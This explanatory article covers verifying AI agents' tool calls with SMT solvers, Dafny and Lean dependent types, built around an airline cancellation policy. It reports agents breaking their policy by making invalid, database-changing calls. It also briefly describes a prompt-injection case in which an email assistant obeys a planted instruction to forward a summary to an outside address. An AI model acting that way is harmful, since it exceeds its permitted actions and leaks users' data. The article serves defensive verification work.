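# Verifying AI agents with SMT solvers and dependent types

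## Agents, specifications and what a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that software meets a stated requirement. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints over values such as numbers and strings can all hold at once. A dependent type system lets programmers write types that express properties of a program's values, and it accepts the program only with a proof of those properties. Computer scientists developed both for ordinary software. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied them to AI agents, which make bookings, issue refunds and send messages for people, and sometimes break the rules they work under.

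### The agent loop and the cancellation rule

An agent is a language model, or another learned controller, that acts on the world, usually by calling tools in a loop. The model receives text containing its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of functions it may use. It produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text. The model then produces the next step from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the task is over.

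Much of the research uses an airline's customer-service desk as its specimen. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated service tasks, supplies functions for looking up and changing reservations, along with a policy: the rules, in ordinary English, that say which actions the agent may take. Its policy permits a cancellation within 24 hours of booking, or when the airline itself cancelled the flight, and only if the passenger has used no part of the trip. A fuller text of the rule, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints, has further exceptions for business class and for travel insurance. Without the exceptions, the rule is short:

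> The agent may cancel a reservation only if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours and has not flown any of its flights.

Suppose a customer booked 30 hours ago and has not flown. The agent must not cancel, but this case is easy to get wrong. The policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor benchmark, sets the current time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, so this customer booked at 9 a.m. on the 14th and can truthfully say "I booked it yesterday".

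In the benchmark, only the policy text in the agent's prompt stops it from cancelling anyway. The *τ-bench* policy includes the warning "The API does not check these for the agent", and the cancellation function will run on any reservation that exists. The policy text makes a compliant answer more likely because the model's output depends on its input, but no component of the loop makes the 24-hour rule a condition on the function.

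Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, ran an agent built on GPT-4.1 through the 50 airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, and about half of its write calls (the calls that change the database) were invalid. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of a small model's failures on the same tasks were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. They also put four automatic checks in front of the tools for the stronger gpt-5.2, and at least one check blocked a call in 43 of 250 runs. Some of those blocks may have been false alarms, since one of the four checks had been right only 5% of the time when it fired on the small model. These models are old by now, and newer ones probably break the policy less often, but a lower rate would still leave some violations.

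Tool results can contain text written by other people. They enter the same input stream as the instructions, and a model cannot reliably tell the two apart. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* describes an email assistant that fetches a mailbox, reads a message telling it to forward a summary to an outside address, and does so. This attack is called prompt injection, and adding another instruction to the prompt does not guarantee protection against it.

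### Testing and proof

People usually gain confidence in a program by testing it on some cases. For the cancellation rule, a tester might try a reservation 10 hours old, one 30 hours old, and one 10 hours old with a flight already used. If all three results are correct, the tester knows only that the program handles those three cases.

Edsger Dijkstra's *On the reliability of programs* shows how little testing can establish. His university had a machine that multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were $2^{54}$ possible multiplications, and it performed about $2^{14}$ a second. Trying each one once would have taken some 30,000 years. In *Structured programming* he drew the famous moral that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception, which is that if a function has a small finite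 set of inputs, one can try them all. Conversations with customers have too many possible inputs for that. A language model may also answer the same input differently on two occasions, so repeating a test can give a different result.

A proof gets at the untested cases through the structure of the program. Suppose the following code stands between the agent and the booking system:

```
if now - booked <= 24 hours and not flown:
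    cancel
else:
    refuse
```

The program reaches the cancellation line only when both conditions hold, and the other branch cancels nothing. There are no further branches, so the rule holds for every booking time and every clock reading, including those never tested.

"Every" here means every case that the proof's model includes. Suppose the model and the code both measure time in whole hours, dropping the minutes. A reservation made 24 hours and 40 minutes ago then counts as 24 hours old, the comparison succeeds, and the airline loses a fare it was entitled to keep. The proof is still correct, but its model left out the minutes. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, on which much of program proof is based, begins with a similar mismatch. Computer integers have a largest value, unlike mathematical integers, so a proof about mathematical integers may fail for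 computer integers.

### The working vocabulary

A specification is a property stated in a formal language, against which one checks something. For the cancellation rule it could read

$$\text{cancel}(r) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{now} - \text{booked}(r) \le 24\,\text{h} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{flown}(r),$$

or in words: if the agent cancels reservation $r$, then at that moment the booking is at most 24 hours old and the customer has flown no part of it. Some policies go into this form more willingly than others. *PROBE* (2026), a test environment for flight-booking agents, has 20 policies, and for 16 of them its designers could write an exact check over the tool calls, their results, the agent's replies and the database. The other four turned on matters such as whether the agent had really obtained an explicit confirmation, and during training these went to a hybrid check that included a language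 model as judge.

A precondition is what must hold before a step, and a postcondition is what the step guarantees afterwards. Hoare wrote $P\,\{Q\}\,R$ to mean that if $P$ is true before program $Q$ starts, then $R$ is true when $Q$ finishes. If $Q$ is the cancellation function, the precondition $P$ is the right-hand side of the formula above, and the postcondition $R$ is that the reservation's status is "cancelled". $R$ should also require every other reservation to stay as it was, since otherwise a function that cancelled every reservation would satisfy it. Hoare pointed out that the notation does not guarantee that $Q$ finishes.

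A trace is the recorded sequence of tool calls, with their arguments and results. The bad run with the 30-hour reservation leaves a trace with two entries: a look-up that returned a booking time of 9 a.m. on 14 May, and a successful call to cancel. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard account of the requirements we can place on such sequences. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. An execution that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever. A program has a property if all its possible executions are in the set.

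A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. In their definition, if an execution $\sigma$ violates the property $P$, then there is a point $i$ after which no continuation can rescue it:

$$\sigma \not\models P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\,\beta \not\models P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states and $\beta$ is any way of going on. The cancellation rule is a safety property. Once the second entry of the bad trace is there, the agent has broken the rule, and rebooking the customer afterwards does not change that.

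A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every customer who asks for a permitted cancellation gets it. Any finite trace $\alpha$ has some continuation that satisfies the property, $\forall \alpha\,\exists \beta: \alpha\beta \models P$. However long the agent has delayed, it could still make the cancellation. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a full requirement on an agent will generally have both a safety part and a liveness part.

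The difference between safety and liveness matters in practice for two reasons. First, a system can satisfy a safety property trivially by never doing the thing in question, as Lamport notes of a similar case in *Session 9 Liveness*. An airline agent that never calls a tool obeys the cancellation rule. Second, a runtime monitor can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those that break the specification, but Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a mechanism that has seen only the steps so far cannot enforce other kinds of property. Adding a deadline can help. A monitor cannot enforce "the customer eventually gets the cancellation", but "the customer gets it within ten tool calls" is a safety property, because a trace of ten calls without a cancellation already violates it.

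The checker is sound if it never approves a cancellation that the specification forbids, and complete if it approves every cancellation that the specification permits. If a cautious programmer sets the limit at 23 hours, the checker is sound but incomplete, because it rejects a permitted cancellation at 23 and a half hours. A checker that is complete but unsound results if the programmer forgets to exclude flights that have already flown. A claim of soundness always depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. For the airline, this includes the proof tool, the clock and the booking records.

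### What Rice's theorem rules out

People often object that verifying agents is impossible because of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No program can answer this question correctly in every case. Suppose a program $D$ could. Write a program $G$ that runs $D$ on $G$'s own code, then loops forever if $D$ returns "stops" and stops if $D$ returns "loops". $D$ is then wrong about $G$, which contradicts the assumption that $D$ is always correct.

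Rice's theorem extends this to behaviour in general. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. In the airline example, for any machine $M$ and input $w$, an agent could write a program that simulates $M$ on $w$ and then, if the simulation finishes, cancels the 30-hour reservation. This program breaks the rule exactly when $M$ stops on $w$, so a checker that always gave the right verdict would solve the halting problem. The textbook proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces in an appendix, uses the same construction.

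In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies the result to a gatekeeper that must approve or reject programs written by an AI assistant. When the gatekeeper enforces a prohibition, running a program will eventually expose any violation, but no checkable set of rules can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones. One of his example programs searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture. He also shows that any sound rulebook of $n$ bits fails to certify some compliant program of about $n$ bits, so adding rules will always leave some compliant programs uncertified.

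But the theorem only rules out a single method that works on all programs. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and the proof for the four-line check above takes less than a paragraph. Pérez-Acle's own simulations on 2.2 million random programs also suggest that the hard cases are adversarial and rarely occur in random programs. Decades earlier, Dijkstra had advised giving up the search for ways to prove arbitrary programs correct and writing "intellectually manageable programs" instead.

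There are several ways to apply that advice, often in combination. Some verifiers restrict the language. Meijer has the model write its plan in a fixed format, as steps that call tools from a known list, which leaves far less room for a hidden simulation of $M$. Other verifiers require annotations. If an agent's program loops through a list of reservations and cancels the eligible ones, the author supplies an invariant, such as "so far the program has cancelled only eligible reservations". The verifier then only has to show that the invariant is true at the start and that one pass through the loop keeps it true, and the claim follows for a list of any length. A verifier may also return "unknown". A gatekeeper that treats "unknown" as a refusal stays sound, but it rejects some harmless programs, which the agent can then try to rewrite in a plainer form.

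### What there is to verify in an agent

The most ambitious target is the network itself. The claim would be that the model never produces a call that cancels an ineligible reservation, in any conversation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, explains that nobody can check this by trying every case, because the model chooses each token, or word fragment, from roughly 100,000 options. A message of only 20 tokens therefore has about $10^{100}$ possible forms. Meijer's approach is to prove things about the model's output without trusting the model.

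Individual actions are much easier to verify. When the agent proposes to cancel a particular reservation, the booking time and flight records are definite values, so the check requires only a comparison and a yes-or-no fact. The halting problem doesn't arise. Winston and colleagues intercept each proposed call, treat the policy as its precondition, and use an SMT solver to decide whether the call goes ahead.

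One can also verify a whole plan, or a program the agent has written, before any of it runs. *Soteria* (2026) checks that every tool call in a plan meets the tool's precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck partway, and that every trace it could produce complies with the policy. A plan usually branches on results not yet known, so this check has to cover reservations the agent has not looked up.

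The software that enforces the rules is ordinary code, so it can still have bugs. A checker that compares the wrong two timestamps will approve the 30-hour cancellation even if the logic was sound on paper. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns each policy rule into a specification in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The model then writes the checker and a proof that the checker agrees with the specification. Lean can confirm that the two match, but it can't confirm that the specification, which the language model also wrote, matches the airline's policy in English.

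## How an SMT solver checks a claim about a program

A set of formulas is satisfiable if some values make all of them true together, and an SMT solver can then print those values. Otherwise the set is unsatisfiable. The solver's search becomes a proof method when one uses it to look for a counterexample. To find out whether a conclusion $G$ follows from premises $F$, one gives the solver $F$ together with the negation of $G$. If that combination is unsatisfiable, there is no case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006), in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*, take this as the definition of entailment:

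$$F \models_T G \quad\text{exactly when}\quad F \wedge \neg G \ \text{is inconsistent with } T.$$

$T$ is a background theory, which fixes the meaning of symbols such as $+$ and $\le$. For example, "hours = 30" and "hours ≤ 24" contradict each other in the theory of arithmetic but are unrelated statements in pure logic.

### The cancellation rule as solver input

The formula for the cancellation rule in the previous section runs one way: if the agent cancels, then the booking is recent and unflown. A solver can use it to forbid a cancellation but never to permit one, because the formula also holds if the airline allows no cancellations at all. A checker that has to answer both ways needs an equivalence:

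$$\text{allowed} \;\Leftrightarrow\; \text{hours} \le 24 \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{flown}.$$

This is slightly stronger than the English sentence, in which "only if" means that the two conditions are required but may not be enough. Someone has to decide that the airline means they are enough, and such decisions are a common source of encoding mistakes.

Most solvers share an input language, SMT-LIB, which Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026), in *The SMT-LIB Standard*, define. The case of the 30-hour reservation looks like this:

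```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(set-logic QF_LIA)
(declare-const hours Int)
(declare-const flown Bool)
(declare-const allowed Bool)
(assert (! (= allowed (and (<= hours 24) (not flown))) :named policy))
(assert (! (= hours 30) :named age))
(assert (! (not flown) :named record))
(assert (! allowed :named claim))
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

Operators come before their arguments, so `(<= hours 24)` means hours ≤ 24. An `=` between two true-or-false terms means they have the same truth value. `QF_LIA` selects linear integer arithmetic without quantifiers. Each `assert` adds a formula, and `:named` gives it a label. The last assertion is the claim being tested, that the airline allows this cancellation.

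The solver first breaks the policy into clauses, each of which is a list of alternatives with at least one true member:

$$(\neg\text{allowed} \vee \text{hours}\le 24), \quad (\neg\text{allowed} \vee \neg\text{flown}), \quad (\text{allowed} \vee \neg(\text{hours}\le 24) \vee \text{flown}).$$

It then goes through these steps:

1. The Boolean part of the solver treats "hours ≤ 24" and "hours = 30" as bare yes-or-no variables. The three single facts force "hours = 30" to be true, "flown" to be false and "allowed" to be true.
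2. Since "allowed" is true, the first clause can hold only if "hours ≤ 24" is true, so the solver sets it to true. This is unit propagation.
3. Every clause now holds, so the problem is satisfiable as far as pure logic goes.
4. The arithmetic solver receives "hours = 30" and "hours ≤ 24" and finds that no number meets both. It returns a new clause, $\neg(\text{hours}=30) \vee \neg(\text{hours}\le 24)$, which is true of all numbers.
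5. The current assignment makes the new clause false. The solver chose none of these values freely, so it has nothing to revise, and the answer is `unsat`.

A real solver would probably simplify so small a problem away before any search began, but the answer would be the same.

The last command returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the labelled assertions that already conflict. Here `(policy age claim)` is enough without the flight record, because 30 hours rules out the cancellation whether or not the customer has flown. An agent that receives this core can tell the customer which condition failed. The standard does not require the smallest possible core, so a solver may also list `record`.

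If the solver returns `unsat` after we assert `allowed`, the policy forbids the cancellation, but `sat` does not prove that the policy permits it. Suppose the booking is 20 hours old and the look-up returned no flight record. The solver returns `sat` for `allowed` because the customer may not have flown, but it would also return `sat` for `(not allowed)` because the customer may have flown.

| Facts supplied | Asserting `allowed` | Asserting `(not allowed)` | Conclusion |
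|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours, not flown | `unsat` | `sat` | forbidden |
| 20 hours, not flown | `sat` | `unsat` | permitted |
| 20 hours, no flight record | `sat` | `sat` | undecided |
| both 20 and 30 hours | `unsat` | `unsat` | the facts contradict each other |

A checker should therefore assert `(not allowed)` and let the call through only if the solver returns `unsat`. The last row shows how this can fail. Contradictory premises entail everything, so if a booking system returned two different ages for one reservation, the checker would approve the cancellation. To prevent this, the checker should first confirm that the policy and the facts are satisfiable together, before it adds `(not allowed)`.

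### Search and learned clauses

The trace above required no guessing, but most problems require some. The standard scheme is DPLL(T). DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who invented the underlying Boolean search, and T stands for the theory. When unit propagation can't force any more values, the solver picks a variable, tries a value for it and propagates again. If a clause becomes false, the solver works out which choices caused the conflict.

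Nieuwenhuis and colleagues give an example that comes to this in words, with six yes-or-no variables:

- if A, then B
- if C, then D
- if E, then not F
- if B and E, then F

The solver tries A, which forces B, and then C, which forces D. It then tries E, which makes F false by the third rule, but the fourth rule requires F to be true. The older procedure would reverse the latest choice, E, and continue. A modern solver derives a new clause from the conflict, "not both B and E", and jumps back to the point just after B, where the clause forces E to be false. The jump discards C, which had nothing to do with the conflict. When there are a thousand such irrelevant choices, skipping them saves a great deal of work, and as long as the solver keeps the learned clause, it will not reach the same conflict again under another combination of C and D.

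Theory solvers add clauses to the search in the same way as the arithmetic solver did in step 4. In the simplest version, the Boolean search completes an assignment, the theory solver checks it, and the search restarts with a new clause if the check fails. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe two improvements. The theory solver can check the assignment while it is still partial, and the search can jump back instead of restarting. It also helps if the theory solver returns a short explanation, because an assignment may contain thousands of entries and a clause that lists them all excludes only that assignment. A short clause such as "hours cannot be both 30 and at most 24" excludes every assignment containing that pair. By 2006 the Boolean part alone could solve industrial problems with tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses.

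### What the theories cover

Two widely used solvers are Z3 and cvc5. Microsoft Research introduced Z3 in the 2008 paper *Z3* as a free tool for verifying and analysing software. The paper *cvc5*, by Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues, describes an open-source solver developed mainly at Stanford and the University of Iowa. Amazon has used CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, to reason about access policies in its cloud service. Both Z3 and cvc5 contain a collection of theory solvers.

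Linear arithmetic covers sums, comparisons and multiplication by constants. cvc5 solves these problems with the simplex method, a standard optimisation algorithm. When the variables must be whole numbers, cvc5 first solves the problem as if fractions were allowed. If the answer is 2.5 passengers, it splits the problem into "at most 2" and "at least 3" and tries each.

The theory of strings covers joining, length, replacement and regular expressions. It can express a rule that the agent may send mail only to addresses ending in the airline's own domain.

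An array maps positions to values, with one operation for reading and one for writing. After a write at position $r$, reading $r$ gives the new value, and reading any other position gives the value it already had. If the booking database is an array of reservation statuses, then "cancel $r$ and leave every other reservation as it was" is a single write.

The theory of bit-vectors covers numbers as a processor stores them, in a fixed number of bits. cvc5 mostly handles it by bit-blasting, which gives each bit its own Boolean variable and translates addition into the logic of an adding circuit.

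One formula can mix all of these. The solver coordinates the parts by working out which of the terms they share are equal.

### From code to a formula

Code changes its variables as it runs, and a formula can't. The statement `x = x + 1` is ordinary in a program and false as an equation. Bjørner and de Moura (2014), in *Applications of SMT solvers to Program Verification*, set out two ways around this. Take a function through which an agent spends a customer's travel credit:

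```
if amount <= balance:
    balance = balance - amount
```

The first way is to give each variable a new name whenever it changes. With $b_0$ for the balance before and $b_1$ for the balance after, the function becomes

$$(\text{amount}\le b_0 \Rightarrow b_1=b_0-\text{amount}) \wedge (\text{amount}> b_0 \Rightarrow b_1=b_0).$$

The second way starts from the property that should hold at the end and works backwards to what must hold at the start, which is called the weakest precondition. For an assignment `x = t`, the verifier replaces $x$ with $t$ in the property. For a conditional, it works backwards through both branches, assuming the condition in the first and its negation in the second.

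Let the property be that the balance never becomes negative. Working backwards through the subtraction turns $\text{balance}\ge 0$ into $\text{balance}-\text{amount}\ge 0$. The missing "else" branch changes nothing, so there the property stays as it is. If the balance also starts out non-negative, the result is

$$\text{balance}\ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \begin{cases}\text{amount}\le\text{balance} \Rightarrow \text{balance}-\text{amount}\ge 0, \text{ and}\\ \text{amount}>\text{balance} \Rightarrow \text{balance}\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

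This formula is a verification condition, meaning that if it is true for all values, the code meets its specification. The solver receives the formula's negation, which could be true in only two ways. Either the amount is at most the balance but the balance minus the amount is negative, or the balance is both non-negative and negative. Both are impossible, so the solver returns `unsat`, and the property holds for every balance and amount.

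"Every amount" includes negative amounts such as −20. With a balance of 50, the test −20 ≤ 50 succeeds and the subtraction gives 70, so the customer gains 20 in credit by spending. The proof is still correct, because 70 isn't negative and the property allows negative amounts. Suppose the specification also requires that the balance never rise. The first branch must then satisfy $\text{balance}-\text{amount}\le\text{balance}$, which means $\text{amount}\ge 0$, and nothing in the code guarantees that. The solver now returns `sat` with a counterexample, such as an amount of −1.

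Meijer gives an agent version of this problem. A user asks to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the model writes a plan that deletes `*.txt`. The plan is correct if the postcondition requires only that those two files be gone. It fails if the specification adds a frame condition, which requires every other file to stay unchanged.

Writing these formulas by hand soon becomes tedious, so verifiers generate them. Leino, in *Dafny*, presented a programming language in which the specification is part of the program. Full proofs of correctness had until then mostly required pen and paper or an interactive proof assistant, with SMT solvers handling only more limited checks. In Dafny the travel-credit function is

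```
method Spend(balance: int, amount: int) returns (after: int)
  requires balance >= 0
  ensures after >= 0
{
  if amount <= balance { after := balance - amount; }
  else { after := balance; }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. Dafny derives the verification condition, passes it to a solver and accepts the method. Adding `ensures after <= balance` makes Dafny report an error. Adding `requires amount >= 0` removes the error, but Dafny must then prove at every call to the method that the amount is not negative. Dafny's beginner's guide says that Dafny will prove that the code matches its annotations, assuming they are correct.

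### When arithmetic wraps around

In mathematical integers, 100 + 100 is 200. A signed 8-bit number runs only from −128 to 127, and results outside that range wrap around by 256, so 100 + 100 becomes 200 − 256 = −56. The claim "the sum of two positive numbers is positive" is true for mathematical integers but false for signed 8-bit numbers, so whether a solver proves or refutes it depends on which theory the formula uses.

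The travel-credit proof used mathematical integers. If the real function uses signed 8-bit numbers, a balance of 100 and an amount of −100 pass the test, but the subtraction gives 200, which overflows to −56, a negative balance that the proof had ruled out. Requiring a non-negative amount happens to fix this too, since the result then always lies between zero and the old balance.

Overflow also affects the wider numbers that real systems use. Bjørner and de Moura compare two ways of finding the midpoint between `low` and `high`: `(low + high) / 2` and `low + (high - low) / 2`. The two are equal in ordinary algebra. With signed 32-bit integers and both values at $2^{30}$, the first gives $-2^{30}$ and the second gives the right answer. An earlier paper, *Applications and Challenges in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (de Moura and Bjørner, 2010), calls it "at best imprecise" to analyse software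 with solvers for mathematical integers. Bit-vectors represent machine arithmetic more faithfully. Dafny's `int` is a mathematical integer, so a proof about it carries over only to code that can store integers of any size.

### Loops

The translation so far works for code without loops. A loop may run any number of times, so no single formula of this kind can list every pass. One workaround is to unroll the loop by copying out its body a fixed number of times. The unrolled code translates into an ordinary formula, which the solver can check without human help.

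*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies a bound of this kind to agent traces. It builds tests of whether agents follow long procedural manuals. For each test, a language model writes a set of checks and, separately, a formal model of what the manual permits. An SMT solver then looks for a sequence of at most $h$ tool calls on which the checks and the formal model disagree. If it finds one, at least one of the two needs repair. If it finds none, a disagreement could still appear at $h+1$ calls. In the airline's case, suppose the look-up function returns ten reservations at a time and the agent's code mishandles the eleventh. Unrolling the loop ten times would never reveal the bug. A bounded check covers every possible run if something else enforces the bound, such as surrounding software that stops every agent after $h$ calls.

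The other way is to supply an invariant, as for the loop over a list of reservations in the previous section. Suppose the agent keeps buying lounge passes at a fixed price for as long as the credit lasts:

```
while amount <= balance:
    balance = balance - amount
```

In this example, the invariant is "balance ≥ 0". The solver must show that the invariant holds before the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that the invariant and the loop's end condition together imply the property wanted after the loop. For the second step, Bjørner and de Moura give the variables that the loop changes arbitrary values satisfying the invariant, so checking one pass covers every pass. Here, that check is the earlier verification condition, which the solver proves immediately.

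After a loop, the verifier can use only the invariant and the fact that the loop has ended. Lecture slides from the University of Iowa call Dafny's loops "opaque" for this reason. Suppose the balance starts at 100 and each pass subtracts 30 until less than 30 is left. The final balance is 10, but if the invariant says only that the balance is never negative, the verifier can prove only that 0 ≤ balance < 30, so it rejects the claim that 10 is left. Adding to the invariant that the balance leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 30 lets the verifier prove the claim. Tools can find some invariants automatically, but often a person or a language model has to supply them.

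Checking a program by hand is easy to get wrong. Bjørner and de Moura's main example is binary search, which looks for a key in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range between `low` and `high`. Their invariant is that everything before `low` is smaller than the key and everything from `high` onwards is larger. They state that the resulting formula is valid, but their program has two branches swapped. When the key is smaller than the middle element, it moves `low` up, so a search for 1 in the array 1, 2, 3 reports that 1 is absent. A solver would reject the program when checking a single pass of the loop, because after the first pass the invariant would require 2 to be smaller than 1.

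An invariant also doesn't show that a loop stops. If a lounge pass costs nothing, the loop above runs forever, even though its balance never becomes negative. To prove that the loop stops, Dafny requires a quantity that decreases with each iteration, and it rejects this loop until the programmer guarantees that the amount charged is above zero.

### Decidable fragments and "unknown"

A class of formulas is decidable if some procedure answers correctly on every formula in it and always finishes. Without quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"), linear arithmetic, equality, arrays and bit-vectors are all decidable. So is arithmetic with products of unknown real numbers, and *Cooperating Techniques for Solving Nonlinear Real Arithmetic in the cvc5 SMT Solver* (Kremer, Reynolds and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete procedure for it. Arithmetic with products of unknown integers is undecidable,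 because a procedure for it would also decide whether any polynomial equation has an integer solution, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that no procedure can do this. Formulas about strings are decidable with some sets of string functions and undecidable with others.

Barbosa and colleagues ran cvc5 and Z3 on the public collection of SMT-LIB problems, with 20 minutes for each problem, the time limit of the solvers' 2021 competition. These are the shares they solved in some of the divisions:

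| Formulas | Decidable? | cvc5 | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, no quantifiers | yes | 99% | 99% |
| Bit-vectors, no quantifiers | yes | 98% | 96% |
| Linear integer arithmetic, no quantifiers | yes | 88% | 87% |
| Nonlinear real arithmetic, no quantifiers | yes | 94% | 90% |
| Nonlinear integer arithmetic, no quantifiers | no | 72% | 76% |
| Equality with quantifiers | no | 55% | 39% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the divisions contain different problems. Both solvers have also had years of further development since. Still, decidable problems can take too long to solve, as about one in eight of the linear integer problems did, and solvers can settle many problems from undecidable classes.

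Quantifiers cause the most trouble. A solver handles "for every flight $f$ on the reservation, the customer has not flown $f$" by substituting particular flights for $f$. If some substitution leads to a contradiction, the answer is `unsat`. If none has so far, the solver often can't determine whether the formula is satisfiable or it just hasn't tried the right substitution. For a reservation with four flights, one can avoid the quantifier by writing out four conditions. Checking a specific case often removes nonlinear arithmetic too. A refund equal to the fare times a percentage is a product of two unknowns when one verifies a program for all customers, but when the agent proposes a specific refund, both numbers are on record and their product is a constant.

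A solver returns `unknown` when it can't decide a formula. The standard predefines two reasons for this, `memout` for running out of memory and `incomplete` for a class of formulas that the solver's methods don't fully cover. If the surrounding software stops the solver after a set time, the same tool call may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Barrett and colleagues therefore include an optional limit on the solver's own effort, which gives the same answer each time on the same machine. An airline checker that asserts `(not allowed)` and permits the cancellation only on `unsat` refuses it in all these cases, but one that asserts `allowed` and blocks the call only on `unsat` would let it through.

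## How dependent types make a program carry its proof

A type determines which values a program may use in a given place. If a function expects a whole number and a programmer gives it text, the type checker reports an error before the program runs. With ordinary types, a `cancel` function can require a reservation, but one booked 30 hours ago has the same type as one booked an hour ago. A dependent type can mention values, so a call to `cancel` can fail to compile because the reservation is too old.

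The examples here use Lean 4. Leonardo de Moura, who had earlier co-written Z3, launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the Lean manual, the project's aim was to combine a small trusted proof checker with the automation of SMT solvers.

### Types that mention a length

The standard first example is a list type that includes the list's length. The textbook *Functional Programming in Lean* calls this type `Vect`. One way to write it is:

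```
inductive Vect (Entry : Type) : Nat → Type where
  | nil : Vect Entry 0
  | cons (first : Entry) (rest : Vect Entry k) : Vect Entry (k + 1)
```

`Nat` is the type of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `Entry` is the type of the list's entries. `nil` is the empty list, of length 0. `cons` adds an entry to the front of a list of length `k`, giving a list of length `k + 1`. `Vect String 3` is therefore the type of lists of exactly three strings, and using `nil` where that type is expected is a type error.

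Suppose a program pairs passengers with seats. Given five passengers and three seats, Lean's ordinary `List.zip` returns three pairs and silently drops two passengers. For passengers and seats, the `Vect` version has the type

```
Vect Passenger n → Vect Seat n → Vect (Passenger × Seat) n
```

Both inputs have the same `n`, so a call with five passengers and three seats doesn't compile. The type also catches mistakes inside functions. One faulty function in the textbook should make a list of `n` copies of a value but adds each copy twice. Lean accepts it with ordinary lists but rejects it with `Vect`, because the code produces a list of length `k + 1` where the type requires length `k`. But the type covers only the length, so a function that put the passengers in the wrong order would still compile.

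A related type, `Fin n`, prevents an index from running past the end of a list. A value of `Fin n` packages a number with a proof that the number is less than `n`, so `Fin 3` contains only 0, 1 and 2. However, Lean reduces a number written in the source code modulo `n`. The literal 45 becomes 5 in `Fin 10`, so a program that looks up row 45 of a ten-row cabin gets row 5 without any error.

### Propositions as types

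`Fin` can store a proof like a piece of data because every proposition in Lean is a type whose values are proofs of that proposition. For example, `rfl` (short for reflexivity) is a value of the type `1 + 1 = 2` because both sides compute to the same number. Using `rfl` as a proof of `1 + 1 = 15` gives a type mismatch, the same kind of error as using text where a number is expected.

Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence. It covers the other logical connectives too:

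| Proposition | What a proof of it is |
|---|---|
| A and B | a pair: a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A or B | a proof of either one, with a label for which |
| if A, then B | a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| for every x, B(x) | a function that takes any x and returns a proof of B(x) |
| False | nothing, because this type has no values |
| not A | a function that would turn a proof of A into a proof of False |

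A program that swaps the two halves of a pair is thus a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A". The "for every" row needs dependent types because the result's type depends on the input. Nguyen, in *Type Theory with Lean*, writes this type as $\Pi x{:}A,\,B(x)$ and notes that it generalises both ordinary functions and universal statements.

People rarely write long proofs in this form. They use tactics, small programs that construct the proof. The tactic `decide`, for instance, runs a procedure that checks whether a statement about concrete values is true.

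### What the kernel does

Lean first translates the source code, with its abbreviations and omitted details, into a much simpler core language. A small program called the kernel then checks each translated proof by computing its type and comparing that type with the statement to be proved. To check a function applied to an argument, the kernel confirms that the argument has the type the function expects. If a buggy tactic constructs a bad proof, the kernel rejects it. One can therefore ignore how software found a proof and rely only on the kernel, a design that *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls the de Bruijn criterion.

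The kernel can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author intended. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), which answers a critique of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, separates three issues: whether a statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software is sound, and whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. If the kernel is sound and accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses, but someone still has to read the statement to judge whether it matches the claim.

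The kernel can have bugs too. The worst kind lets someone prove False, and as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains, a proof of False gives a proof of anything. Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to the Lean (2026) release notes, exploiting it required malicious code in the same process as the kernel. Ramana Kumar found the other, in which the kernel failed to check certain arguments of a type. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a repository that used this second bug to get a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture past the kernel.

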